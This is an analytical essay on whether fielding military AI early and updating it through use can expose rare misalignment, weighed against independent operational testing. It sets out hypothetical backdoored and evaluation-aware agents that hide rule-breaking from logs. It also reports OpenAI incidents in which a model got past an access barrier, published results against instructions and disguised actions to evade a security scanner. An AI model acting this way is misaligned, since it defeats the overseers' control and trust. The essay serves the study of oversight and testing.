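# Whether fielding AI early and improving it in use can catch rare misalignment in defence systems

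## What field-then-iterate acquisition is and what it would have to catch

In field-then-iterate acquisition, a military buyer accepts a system that only partly works, gives it to the people who will operate it, and improves it through repeated updates based on their experience. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has favoured this practice since late 2025. According to SC Media, an executive order of September 2025 gave the department its second name, the Department of War.

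The older sequence is slower. Officials write down what a system must do, a contractor builds it, and ordinary military users then try a production-like version under realistic conditions, in what the Pentagon calls an operational test. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently judges whether the system works, and full fielding comes last. The Pentagon has loosened this order before, through what it called spiral development. It delivered a system in increments and used experience with the early ones to set the requirements for the later ones.

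Users of any new equipment find faults that its designers missed, and for most equipment that is reason enough to involve them early. AI models complicate this because some of their failures are rare, with so low a probability per use that a test of ordinary size will probably not show them, and a few of those could kill people the first time they happen. The most troubling come from misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue or favour outcomes that its developers and operators did not intend. A misaligned model may work competently toward the wrong end rather than simply make a mistake. Whether ordinary use would reveal such a failure before it did serious harm depends on how early fielding is carried out and on what counts as catching the failure.

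### From purchase to update

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the practice in a speech to military officials and company executives on 7 November 2025. According to Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*, he called an "85% solution" that troops have today infinitely better than an unachievable perfect one "endlessly undergoing testing". He also promised to buy the partial solution and "iterate together over time to achieve the 100% solution". Hegseth used the figure to describe bids that meet most requirements and miss some, not as a threshold. A buyer who accepts such a bid knows what is missing, perhaps some range or a data link. But a model can meet every written requirement and still have a failure that nobody has seen yet.

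The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, which the Pentagon released with the speech, sets out the steps. Officials present companies with an operational problem instead of a detailed specification, and the companies propose solutions and demonstrate them through models or prototypes. A successful demonstration makes a company eligible for a contract to develop, produce and field its product. For software, Hegseth had already named the Software Acquisition Pathway as the preferred route in March 2025, along with contract types that avoid much of the usual procurement procedure. After delivery, commanders are to follow each product's performance and adoption on live dashboards, and operators' feedback becomes a criterion for evaluating the product and renewing its contract. This gives vendors a commercial reason to please operators, which is good as long as the features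 that please operators also serve them well.

The rest of the plan prioritises delivery time. Hegseth wants fixed delivery cycles, a ceiling on unit cost and a reasonable standard of mission effectiveness; every other attribute "must remain tradable". He wants software updated around the clock, as on a smartphone, and operators working closely enough with engineers to tell them what goes wrong. New officials called portfolio acquisition executives will each be responsible for a group of related programmes, with their pay tied to delivery time, competition and mission outcomes, as Breaking Defense's *Hegseth presses defense execs to move faster* (2025) reported. The strategy also cuts back testing and its oversight, including oversight by the test office, but invests in ranges, test equipment and simulation.

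Some programme officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that iterative development did not apply to their weapon or was not feasible for it. Iterative development is easier to apply to AI than to a ship's hull, because a vendor can replace a model without changing the hardware around it.

Hegseth said the aim was to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase falls short; operational risk is the chance that troops go without something they need in a fight. *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System*, a commentary by people who helped to shape the reforms, likewise says the new executives should balance the two. Sceptics, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth*, worried that products might never mature as promised, or that the Pentagon would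 pay for several programmes where one would do. Those are fair worries about money and schedule, but a hidden fault in a fielded model fits the trade-off badly, because accepting it as an acquisition risk also adds to the operational risk that troops face.

### The AI strategy memo and NSPM-11

Hegseth applied the approach to AI on 9 January 2026 in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which launches or speeds up seven projects. One, GenAI.mil, gives three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models. It launched the month before the memo, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for battle management "from campaign planning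 to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Both the office tool and the battle-management agents are to be improved through what Hegseth calls "continuous field experimentation", which means giving operators the capability, gathering their feedback "within days not years", and pushing out updates faster than an enemy can adapt.

Vendors must also be able to get their latest models to military users within 30 days of public release, and the Pentagon will treat that ability as a primary criterion when it buys models. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" he wants removed, so the board can waive testing rules that the Pentagon made for itself, but not those that Congress wrote into law. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department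 of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* advises contractors to expect shorter timelines for testing and authorisation, and source selections that favour update cadence and observed performance. Under the 30-day requirement, operators who have just learned how one model behaves may be using a different model the next month.

In the Department of War's AI memo, Hegseth writes that the Pentagon must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". He never defines alignment, and elsewhere in the memo he uses related words for agreement between policies, so it is just possible to read the sentence as impatience with bureaucratic consensus. The Navy and Marine Corps do not seem to have read it that way. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, their own AI strategy repeats the trade-off for language models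 and agents that are to run aboard warships, where imperfect alignment means that of the systems themselves.

On that reading, Hegseth ranks two risks without estimating either. He also does not distinguish a model that is slightly too eager to agree with its user from one that behaves well only while somebody is watching, although a commander would presumably accept the first far sooner than the second. In the memo he orders measures of deployment speed, operational cycle length, usage, mission effect, and "model objectivity", by which he means freedom from ideological tuning, but no count of failures. Usage and mission effect will largely decide which AI projects keep their funding.

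President Trump added duties of a different sort on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of the directive presses military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Its assurance section, though, obliges them to make sure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and to test, evaluate, validate and verify it. Each of the four adjectives has a definition:

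- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended ones.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and what results, and to correct it when necessary.

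Steerability comes closest to alignment but is a weaker notion, because developers may be able to shape a model's behaviour without being able to tell whether they have shaped it correctly. The directive's definition of AI incident response has a related gap. It covers "performance degradation" and the loss or spillage of data, from accidents as well as attacks, but it may not cover a model that performs well in pursuit of the wrong objective.

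Readers have disagreed about how much NSPM-11 changes. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from caution first to speed first. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate essays by Nguyen and Horowitz. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, and Nguyen's reading of the assurance standard matters more for rare failures. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, takes the standard to require that users test a system before deployment, monitor it while it runs and be able to cut it off the moment it goes wrong. Nguyen adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Trump ordered agencies to submit standard testing methods for White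 House review within 120 days, by early October 2026, and a test range for AI is to follow if Congress funds it. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the assurance duties to become contract terms.

### Three classes of failure

Early use is much more likely to expose some kinds of failure than others, so it helps to distinguish three kinds. The defence examples are hypothetical.

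**Ordinary error in unfamiliar conditions.** Suppose a model labels vehicles in aerial photographs for intelligence analysts, and its developers trained it on pictures from temperate countries in summer. A unit takes it to the Arctic, where it labels snow-covered fuel trucks as missile launchers. Engineers call the cause distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives later. The model's operational profile, the mix of tasks and conditions it meets in use, now includes conditions it handles poorly. Nothing in the model favours the wrong answer. The error recurs whenever it snows, and an analyst can see it by looking at the photograph. Field-then-iterate acquisition should work for this failure if it works for any failure of AI.

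**A consistent bias toward the wrong goal.** Suppose a model that schedules aircraft maintenance was rewarded in training for high availability, and it learned to favour the availability figure rather than aircraft that are fit to fly. In close calls it recommends postponing an inspection. Each recommendation is defensible, and a tired maintenance chief might have made the same one, so the bias shows only if somebody adds up hundreds of decisions. The bias is present in nearly every use, although the crash it can lead to is rare. Squadrons may even like the tool, in which case it would do well on a measure of usage.

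A model may misbehave only in certain contexts, or conceal its misbehaviour. For example, a cyber-defence agent might report every intrusion during its trials, then ignore one whose traffic contains a particular string of characters, because an adversary planted that response in the training data. A planning agent might respect a restriction in every exercise, then get round it once it infers that the operation is real, and leave the step out of its log. The second case involves evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In both cases, months of good conduct in peacetime are weak evidence about conduct in war, because those months did not include the context that triggers the misbehaviour.

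Only the classifier that wasn't trained on snow is free of misalignment, but all three systems can look identical from the outside. A system that nominates a fuel truck as a target may never have seen snow, may have learned that its trainers rewarded detections, or may be responding to a planted trigger. Engineers who assume the first cause will add winter photographs to the training data. That fixes the first problem, but if the cause was one of the other two, the misalignment remains and the fault is recorded as resolved.

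### What it takes to catch a failure

For early fielding to catch a failure, the failure must occur while the stakes are still tolerable, somebody must notice and report it, and engineers must then trace it to the model and fix it for good. If any of these things doesn't happen, early fielding has not done what its advocates want from it.

Whether a failure occurs depends on exposure, the number of uses in which it could have occurred. Exposure is specific to the failure. Pentagon staff could draft any number of letters with GenAI.mil without adding to the exposure for a fault that arises only when an agent manages a strike. Staged fielding means releasing a system in steps of rising consequence, each conditional on evidence from the step before. It is meant to give such faults a chance to occur early by making the early uses resemble the later ones in everything but the harm they can do.

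To notice a fault, an operator needs something to compare the output with and the will to compare them. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes both less likely. There are also obstacles to reporting, some of them physical. The Decoder describes the Navy's plan for models that keep working when an enemy has jammed or cut a ship's communications. A crew in that position can keep using a faulty model but cannot report the fault or receive a repair.

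Tracing a fault to the model means ruling out the sensor, the data feed, the operator's instructions and every other vendor's component. The Department of War's AI memo requires modular designs that let outside companies swap parts quickly. This should shorten repairs, but it also adds possible causes to check. Under the 30-day rule, the model may have been replaced before anyone examines it. Engineers would need a record of which version was running and what inputs it received.

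Fixing a fault permanently is harder than stopping the reported example. An update can suppress the behaviour that operators complained about without removing the tendency behind it, or it can cause a regression, in which something that used to work stops working. NSPM-11, a White House policy, requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule guards against silent changes but adds a step between diagnosing a fault and fixing it.

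Some arithmetic shows how unforgiving the chain is. Write p₁ to p₅ for the probabilities that the five links hold, each on condition that the earlier ones have held. The probability of a catch is their product:

P(catch) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each link holds four times in five, the whole chain holds about one time in three. If one link holds only one time in twenty, the chain holds at most that often, even if every other link is perfect.

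Iteration works well for common faults because they recur, so engineers are likely to diagnose at least one instance even if most are missed. Suppose that operators notice half of a model's errors and report half of those, and that engineers trace half of the reports. A single error then has one chance in eight of being diagnosed, but twenty independent errors of the same kind give a 93 per cent chance that at least one is. Snow-covered trucks will cause twenty errors in a week, whereas a failure that happens once, in a crisis, has only the one chance in eight. The calculation also fails for the maintenance scheduler because the chances of noticing its errors are not independent. Whatever made the first postponed inspection look reasonable makes the twentieth look reasonable too. If a model conceals what it does, the chance of noticing an error also depends partly on the model's own behaviour.

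The main views on field-then-iterate acquisition for AI differ over which step fails. Those who favour early fielding trust operators to notice and report what matters, and think delay is the greater danger. Advocates of independent testing expect problems at the first two steps, because the costly failure may first occur in combat and busy users see only what they happen to check. Others focus on concealed misbehaviour. They doubt that testers would notice it any more reliably than operators would, or that retraining a model that has shown it would remove the underlying tendency as well as the visible signs.

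## The case for fielding early and improving with operators

Advocates of early fielding accept that unfinished systems will fail, but they expect operators working beside engineers to fix the important failures sooner than a longer test programme would. Hegseth describes this as a race, telling an audience at SpaceX in January 2026 that "the fastest innovator and iterator will be the winner", as The Daily Signal's *Hegseth Declares War on Pentagon Bureaucracy* reported. In the Department of War AI memo, signed a few days earlier, he told officials to "weaponize learning speed" and asked for projects in which failure speeds up improvement.

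Bryan Clark, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, worked with the Pentagon before it released the acquisition reforms. In Defense One's *The Pentagon chooses learning over losing*, he argues that any version of a weapon, sensor or drone stays relevant only briefly, so the means of producing the next version matter more than the current one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* similarly concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Clark's main concern is an enemy who adapts, while OpenAI's is models whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Even if early fielding helps against an adapting enemy, that may therefore be weak evidence that it would expose misalignment.

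### Conditions that no test range reproduces

Clark's evidence comes largely from older American weapons that stopped working well in Ukraine. In October 2025 Ukrainian air defenders realised that their Patriot interceptors were missing ballistic missiles, because Russia had changed the missiles' flight profiles and was launching enough at once to overwhelm the defence. Engineers from both countries began reprogramming the decades-old software. Earlier in the war, Ukrainian troops had found that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell costing more than $100,000, no longer hit its targets once Russia jammed the signal.

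Patriot is a better example than Excalibur because testers could have jammed Excalibur's GPS receiver but could not have rehearsed tactics that Russia had yet to invent. Excalibur also shows that finding a fault may not lead to a repair. The shell had no other way to navigate, so the Ukrainians came to rely on terrain-mapping drones alongside ordinary artillery.

They keep those drones useful by updating them much faster. According to Clark, soldiers and technicians reprogram radios and control software and change their tactics every day to counter the latest Russian jammers. Clark doesn't count the failures or the repairs, but daily reprogramming implies that failures are common. Crews notice them easily because a jammed drone stops responding. The enemy's equipment causes these failures, so they are not misalignment. They are also affordable. Ukraine makes millions of drones a year, many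 for less than $1,000 each, according to Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, presents this rapid iteration as a model for American forces. Losing a cheap drone to learn about a new jammer is worthwhile, but the same method would be hard to defend for a system that chooses targets.

The fullest evidence on military AI comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force that has spent years tuning the Maven Smart System. Maven gathers satellite images and other sensor data, uses computer vision to highlight possible targets, and sends requests to strike them through the chain of command. The corps improved Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now take place three times a year, according to the Department of War. Soldiers start with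 simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets, and developers and testers also take part.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how this worked. Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco's team at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors. The team also attended a development exercise. The corps was a partner in the project and supplied data and access. Its developers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing, feedback and release, timed to match the exercises, and engineers sat beside soldiers to teach them the system and note what frustrated them. With Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000, although Probasco gives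 no error rates.

Probasco reports ordinary faults, and there is no sign that any algorithm had learned the wrong goal. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Probasco doesn't say how often either happened, but weather changes all the time, and a drop in performance when it does is an example of distribution shift, much like the hypothetical model's mislabelling of snow-covered trucks.

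The exercises also made faults easier to see than they would be in war, because somebody on a practice range knows where the targets are and can establish what the software missed, which may never be possible over enemy territory. The corps did not depend on operators alone, since a contractor, MORSE Corporation, carried out continuous test and evaluation. The programme also sometimes gave rival vendors the same task, which would help expose a weak algorithm. Scarlet Dragon is therefore good evidence for frequent, realistic trials with testers present, but much weaker evidence for cutting back on testing because operators will find the faults. In a 2026 follow-up, CSET recommended that other commands adopt the corps's methods and deploy similar tools during real operations, partly to give engineers feedback. It also wanted the Pentagon to fund evaluation teams at those commands.

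### More users than any test

A trial of a few hundred uses will probably miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses. A million people who each use the same tool once a day would run into that failure about ten times a day. In May 2026 Stanley told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users and Maven over 50,000, and that the Pentagon had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents through GenAI.mil.

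In combat, operators also use AI in ways that resemble the uses people worry about. The United States began its war with Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. By the time Stanley testified, the total number of targets struck had passed 13,000.

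But using a system only works as a trial if somebody can tell whether it went well. That can take a long time, even after a disaster. Investigators were still examining the bombing of a school in Minab, which killed more than 170 people on the war's first day, when *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) described it in May. Stanley told the subcommittee that the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare worked but how to scale it, and cited figures for users, speed and targets struck. He gave no figure for targets that the software had identified wrongly. Without one, the 13,000 strikes show that people relied heavily on the system but not how often it was right, and office work on GenAI.mil can't show that either.

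US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, built many of its tools during the same war. Its leaders moved data scientists and engineers from another building to the floor of the operations centre, where operators could bring them problems directly. They made about 33 apps in the first two weeks, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, wanted a working first version within 24 hours, followed by feedback and refinement. One tool read incoming State Department cables and summarised those that might affect the command's access to bases or its overflight rights. Another gave the commander a morning update on what had moved and what was late. It did in about 15 seconds what had taken four or five people hours.

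Samuelson judged the morning report by the labour it saved, and neither it nor the cable reader is an example of operators catching a fault. Operators would soon notice an app that crashed or showed yesterday's flights. They would be much less likely to notice a cable missing from the summary, because the summary would still look complete and nobody would be reading all the cables any more. If the missing cable withdrew permission to fly over a country, the command might learn of it only when that country turned an aircraft back.

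Logistics can absorb some mistakes like this. Gen. Randall Reed, who leads the command, said that it never plans around "a single point of success", as DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) reported. With alternative ports, airfields and fuel stores available, one bad recommendation need not stop a shipment, which makes logistics a sensible place to try new tools early. But Reed has also warned, in DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026), of adversaries manipulating algorithms until logisticians make "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". An adversary able to do this would have good reason to wait for a crisis.

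Wide use does show the services where a tool falls well short of its promise. Paul Damchik, a technical adviser to the Army's intelligence staff, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had proved its value. But he said people had continually overpromised automated analysis, which "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). Analysts will readily notice a limitation that broad.

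### What waiting costs

Hegseth has said that the United States is "playing a dangerous game with potentially fatal consequences", DefenseScoop reported. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth now wants officials to treat barriers in test and evaluation as "operational risks", not just as a bureaucratic nuisance. His argument has support outside the administration. In *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn agree that falling behind is now a far greater risk than overspending, and point out that the slow process often delivers faulty systems anyway. But they warn that the reforms could go too far, and would fail if they undermined the testing that verifies whether new equipment works.

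The most direct example of the harm delay might cause comes from Air Force Special Operations Command. On the first day of the Iran war, a small team there saw that MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft were at risk. People needed 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret intelligence to a crew. The team used AI tools to convert it to a lower classification and put it in cockpits within two to three seconds, while people supervised the process instead of taking part in every step. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who heads the command, told senators he had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days.

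The claim is plausible, since a warning that arrives half an hour late may be useless, but outsiders cannot check it. In *Statement for the Record*, Conley (2026) argues that fielding capabilities in combat gives commanders options that would otherwise take years. He acknowledges combat losses but does not say how many aircraft the tool saved. *Air Force dubs MQ-9 the MVP of Epic Fury* (Air Force Times, 2026) reports that the United States lost 24 Reapers in the campaign and that 42 U.S. aircraft of all kinds were lost or damaged. There might have been more losses without the tool, so these figures don't refute Conley. Analysts would have to compare similar flights with and without the tool to estimate its effect.

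Conley described the tool's benefits but gave senators no example of a fault. Some faults would be hard for crews to report. If a missile hit a drone, its crew might not know that they should have received a warning first. If the tool sent an aircrew information too secret for their cockpit, they would have no reason to complain.

Some simple algebra helps to show when waiting is justified. Suppose a tool saves b lives a month and a thorough test would take D months, so that waiting costs bD lives. Suppose it also has a hidden fault that could kill L people. Let q be the probability that the fault does so if it is still present at fielding, allowing for the chance that operators catch it first. Let t be the probability that the test would find the fault and lead engineers to remove it. Waiting then saves more lives than it costs if

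t × q × L > b × D

A tool that saves two lives a month would save 24 during a year's delay for testing. Suppose that the fault could kill 1,000 people and that the test has an even chance of removing it. If q is 2 per cent, the test saves 10 lives on average, so fielding early is better. If q is 10 per cent, it saves 50, so the Pentagon should wait. Neither Hegseth nor Conley estimates q, which for a rare failure is also the hardest of these quantities to learn from experience.

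The case for fielding AI early is strongest when a war has already begun, as it had for Conley's team. In peacetime, a tool that helps only in combat saves few lives, so delaying it does little harm if it is fielded before fighting starts. But nobody can guarantee that it will be, and troops who have never used a tool before a war may have to learn its faults in combat.

### Faster repairs

Clark argues that modern military competition depends on constant adaptation, and that "traditionalists" who fear deadlines will produce poor-quality weapons misunderstand this. On this view, a flaw matters less when the next version is weeks away. The 18th Airborne Corps worked to a 90-day cycle, and Ukrainian drone units make changes daily.

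A fault lasts until somebody notices it and engineers repair it, and a faster update cycle shortens only the repair. Assuming that operators recognise a fault the first time it appears, cutting the repair time from 90 days to one reduces the duration of a fault that appears about once a day from about 91 days to about two. If the fault appears once in two years on average, the same improvement reduces its duration by only 11 per cent, from about 820 days to 731, and the fault may do its damage the first time it appears.

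Quick updates remain useful after a rare failure, because a commander who can get a corrected model overnight has less reason to keep using one that has just done something alarming. Practice with minor faults may also prepare people for serious ones. Maj. Adam Schinder, an Army observer whom Probasco quotes, said that repeated exercises let the corps take on small problems with less stress and solve them step by step. It is harder to say whether the same engineers and soldiers would recognise a more serious problem, since they have practised on faults that somebody had already noticed.

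### Misalignment that OpenAI found in use

None of the military examples includes a failure that was clearly rare or that anyone traced to misalignment. A critic could therefore object that early fielding catches frequent faults, which are easy to find. The best reply is that OpenAI found misalignment through use after its own tests had missed it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which the company monitored while giving staff limited internal access to it. When the model met a restriction, it often kept trying where earlier models would have stopped. Once it spent an hour finding a way past the barrier that blocked its outside access, then posted its results publicly despite instructions to share them only on an internal channel. Another time it disguised its actions so that a security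 scanner would not block its attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions. Both incidents were misalignment, because the model was working competently towards its task by means that its users had not authorised.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session, because steps that look harmless individually can together produce an unacceptable result. The monitor can halt the session and alert the user. Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and staff judged those they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no further serious circumvention of its safeguards.

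OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. Advocates of early fielding see the case as an answer to the objection about easy faults, because people using the model found a serious problem that testers had missed, and found it before the company expanded access. OpenAI still calls testing before deployment essential, and argues for combining it with closely watched use so that each improves the other.

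The incidents are weaker evidence about rare failures. OpenAI gives no rates, but if the model "often" kept trying, the tendency was probably common. The company's tests missed it because they suited models that worked for shorter periods. A longer test might have exposed the same behaviour, since the public posting happened while the model was attempting a benchmark. The model also made little effort to deceive the people it was working for. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner, which made the reviewers' job easier than it would have been with a model that kept quiet.

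Monitoring also didn't prevent every consequence. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but others had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The leak revealed a useful technique for training small language models, but a military agent that acted outside its authority for an hour could do irreversible harm.

OpenAI's broader doctrine depends on AI improving gradually enough for lessons from one system to help with the next. When the company initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, it expected the most powerful AI to arrive in a sudden leap and saw heavy caution with weaker systems as practice. It now treats each system as preparation for a slightly more capable one, though it concedes that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones. It also says it may have to confine some future models to controlled settings or trusted users. In defence, the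 danger can increase suddenly even when the model hasn't changed, for example when a unit takes a planning agent from an exercise to a war.

OpenAI's approach was safe because the company limited access, monitored the model closely and was willing to stop. In his AI memo, Hegseth calls for quick feedback and updates, but he does not make fielding conditional on any of those precautions. A commander would also lose far more by stopping. OpenAI temporarily lost the use of a research model, whereas a headquarters that switched off Maven during a war would return to targeting that, by Stanley's account, takes days instead of seconds.

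## The case for independent testing before fielding

OpenAI's own staff decided when their model was ready for wider access. Supporters of independent testing want someone outside the programme to make that judgment about military AI before troops depend on the system. They argue that an independent tester can create dangerous conditions on purpose instead of waiting for them to arise in war, and has nothing to gain from a good result. The history of weapons testing supports both arguments. But officials have sometimes left faults unrepaired for years after testers found them, and very little of the public record concerns AI.

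### How an operational test works

While a weapon is in development, its manufacturer may test prototypes against the contract and revise the design. An operational test is stricter, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (DOT&E is the Pentagon's test office). Testers use weapons from the production line and maintain them by the procedures troops will follow, and the law bars the manufacturer from taking part. *The Value of Rigorous Statistical and Analytical Techniques in Test & Evaluation* (2016), a briefing on the office's methods, also calls for representative troops and realistic threats.

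Testers can run only a limited number of trials, so they choose the conditions carefully. Suppose they want to know how darkness, snow, jamming and an inexperienced operator affect an AI tool that finds vehicles in aerial photographs. Each factor can be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations. If the testers run each combination twice, they need 32 trials, and they can use every trial to assess all four factors, because each factor is present in half the trials and absent in the other half. Changing one factor at a time from a common baseline would take 80 trials to give comparisons of the same size. Statisticians call the more efficient method design of experiments, and the test office, DOT&E, still advocates it in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) as a way to get the most from scarce resources.

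With only two trials per combination, a fault that appears one time in ten under one particular combination has about a four in five chance of appearing in neither trial.

Testers do much better when they know which condition to fear. Let f be the share of ordinary uses in which a dangerous condition arises, and c the probability that the system fails when it does. Then

failure rate in ordinary use = f × c

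failure rate in a test that always creates the condition = c

If an enemy tries to deceive a model in one use out of 1,000, and succeeds one time in ten, users will see the first failure after 10,000 uses on average. A tester who attempts the deception every time will see it after about ten attempts. But testers have no advantage if none of them thinks of that deception, and they may run too few trials to see a failure if the model rarely fails even when they try it.

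Somebody outside the programme then judges the results. According to the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), the law requires the test office's director to say whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Adequacy matters because a programme can always pass an easy test. In the 1980s an Air Force colonel, James Burton, struggled for years to make the Army fire live antitank weapons at a Bradley fighting vehicle carrying its normal load of fuel and ammunition. Congress made such tests part of the office's duties in 1986.

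### The legal duty and the manual for AI

Congress created the test office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in combat and the Sergeant York air-defence gun failed. As POGO describes the law, the Pentagon may not decide to build more than a small share of the planned number of a weapon, often 10 per cent, until the office has reported to Congress. The defence secretary can then proceed despite a bad report, as happened with the F-35 fighter. The reporting requirement covers programmes above a certain cost and any that the secretary designates as major, and the office's director may add others.

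The Barrier Removal Board can't waive these statutory tests. But a cost threshold works better for ships than for software subscriptions, and a limit on early production does little to limit the use of a model that engineers can copy to every headquarters on the same afternoon.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the Pentagon's procedures for testing AI. Testers must keep some data that the developers never see, so that developers cannot tune a model to the test. The data should include examples unlike those used in training, and allow for false or mistaken inputs. Test plans must provide for simulating "infrequent and dangerous conditions". Testers must also attack the model, for instance by corrupting its data or disguising what it sees, and find out whether users recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. The Pentagon also requires a plan for monitoring the system once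 it is fielded, and wants testers to support the means to return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

These procedures would help with two of the hypothetical failures described earlier. Testing on withheld winter photographs would expose the model that mislabels snow-covered trucks. For the maintenance scheduler, testers could collect several hundred past inspection decisions, have independent engineers judge each one, and check whether the model's errors favoured keeping aircraft available.

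However, the Pentagon excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning from the manual until test methods for them mature. Generative AI includes the language models on GenAI.mil. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding some results over others. The imaginary scheduler learned to favour the wrong figure this way, and developers use the same method to train real agents. The manual therefore leaves out the systems that cause most worries about misalignment.

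### Why outsiders should judge the model

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that the Pentagon already knew how to assess dangerous technology and is abandoning that knowledge when it comes to AI. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to the general benchmarks on which AI companies test their models. Aviation regulators certify a particular design for particular conditions, and would learn little from a test of vehicles in general. Likewise, a model's score on puzzles is poor evidence of how well it will find targets.

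They also want somebody other than the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers who build safety-critical equipment work to explicit limits. At the strictest of the four levels that Khlaaf and West describe, a safety function may fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. AI companies often rely instead on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful outputs. This can reveal bad behaviour, but it doesn't by itself show that a system meets such a limit. Outsiders can't easily check, because companies keep secret how they made their models and militaries classify how troops use them.

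When the Pentagon awarded contracts to four AI companies in 2025, Khlaaf said test and evaluation normally takes much longer than those awards allowed. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf called independent assessment of companies' claims "an existing core requirement of military and safety-critical systems".

Khlaaf makes this case on grounds of safety, not misalignment. In the paper with West, Khlaaf criticises AI companies for replacing safety, which concerns harm to people and equipment, with alignment, which concerns what a system intends. On this view, a tester who finds that a model nominates too many fuel trucks as targets can keep it out of a targeting cell without knowing why it does so, which is a real strength of the approach. But engineers still need to know the cause to repair the model, and the measured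 failure rate is useful only if the model behaves in service as it did in the test.

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (August 2026), Jordan Kane, a fellow at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the removal of old barriers to adoption. They called the traditional "test now, deploy forever" approach obsolete for models that change every few months, but objected that the Pentagon has built nothing to replace it. The Pentagon relies on vendors to assess their own products, although the vendors profit from a favourable assessment.

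They want outside laboratories at universities and federally funded research centres to compare each model's accuracy with that of human analysts on classified operational data. The laboratories would also test for invented facts and for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the material it reads, and would repeat these tests with every new version. Other experiments would measure how carefully operators check a model's output when working at wartime speed.

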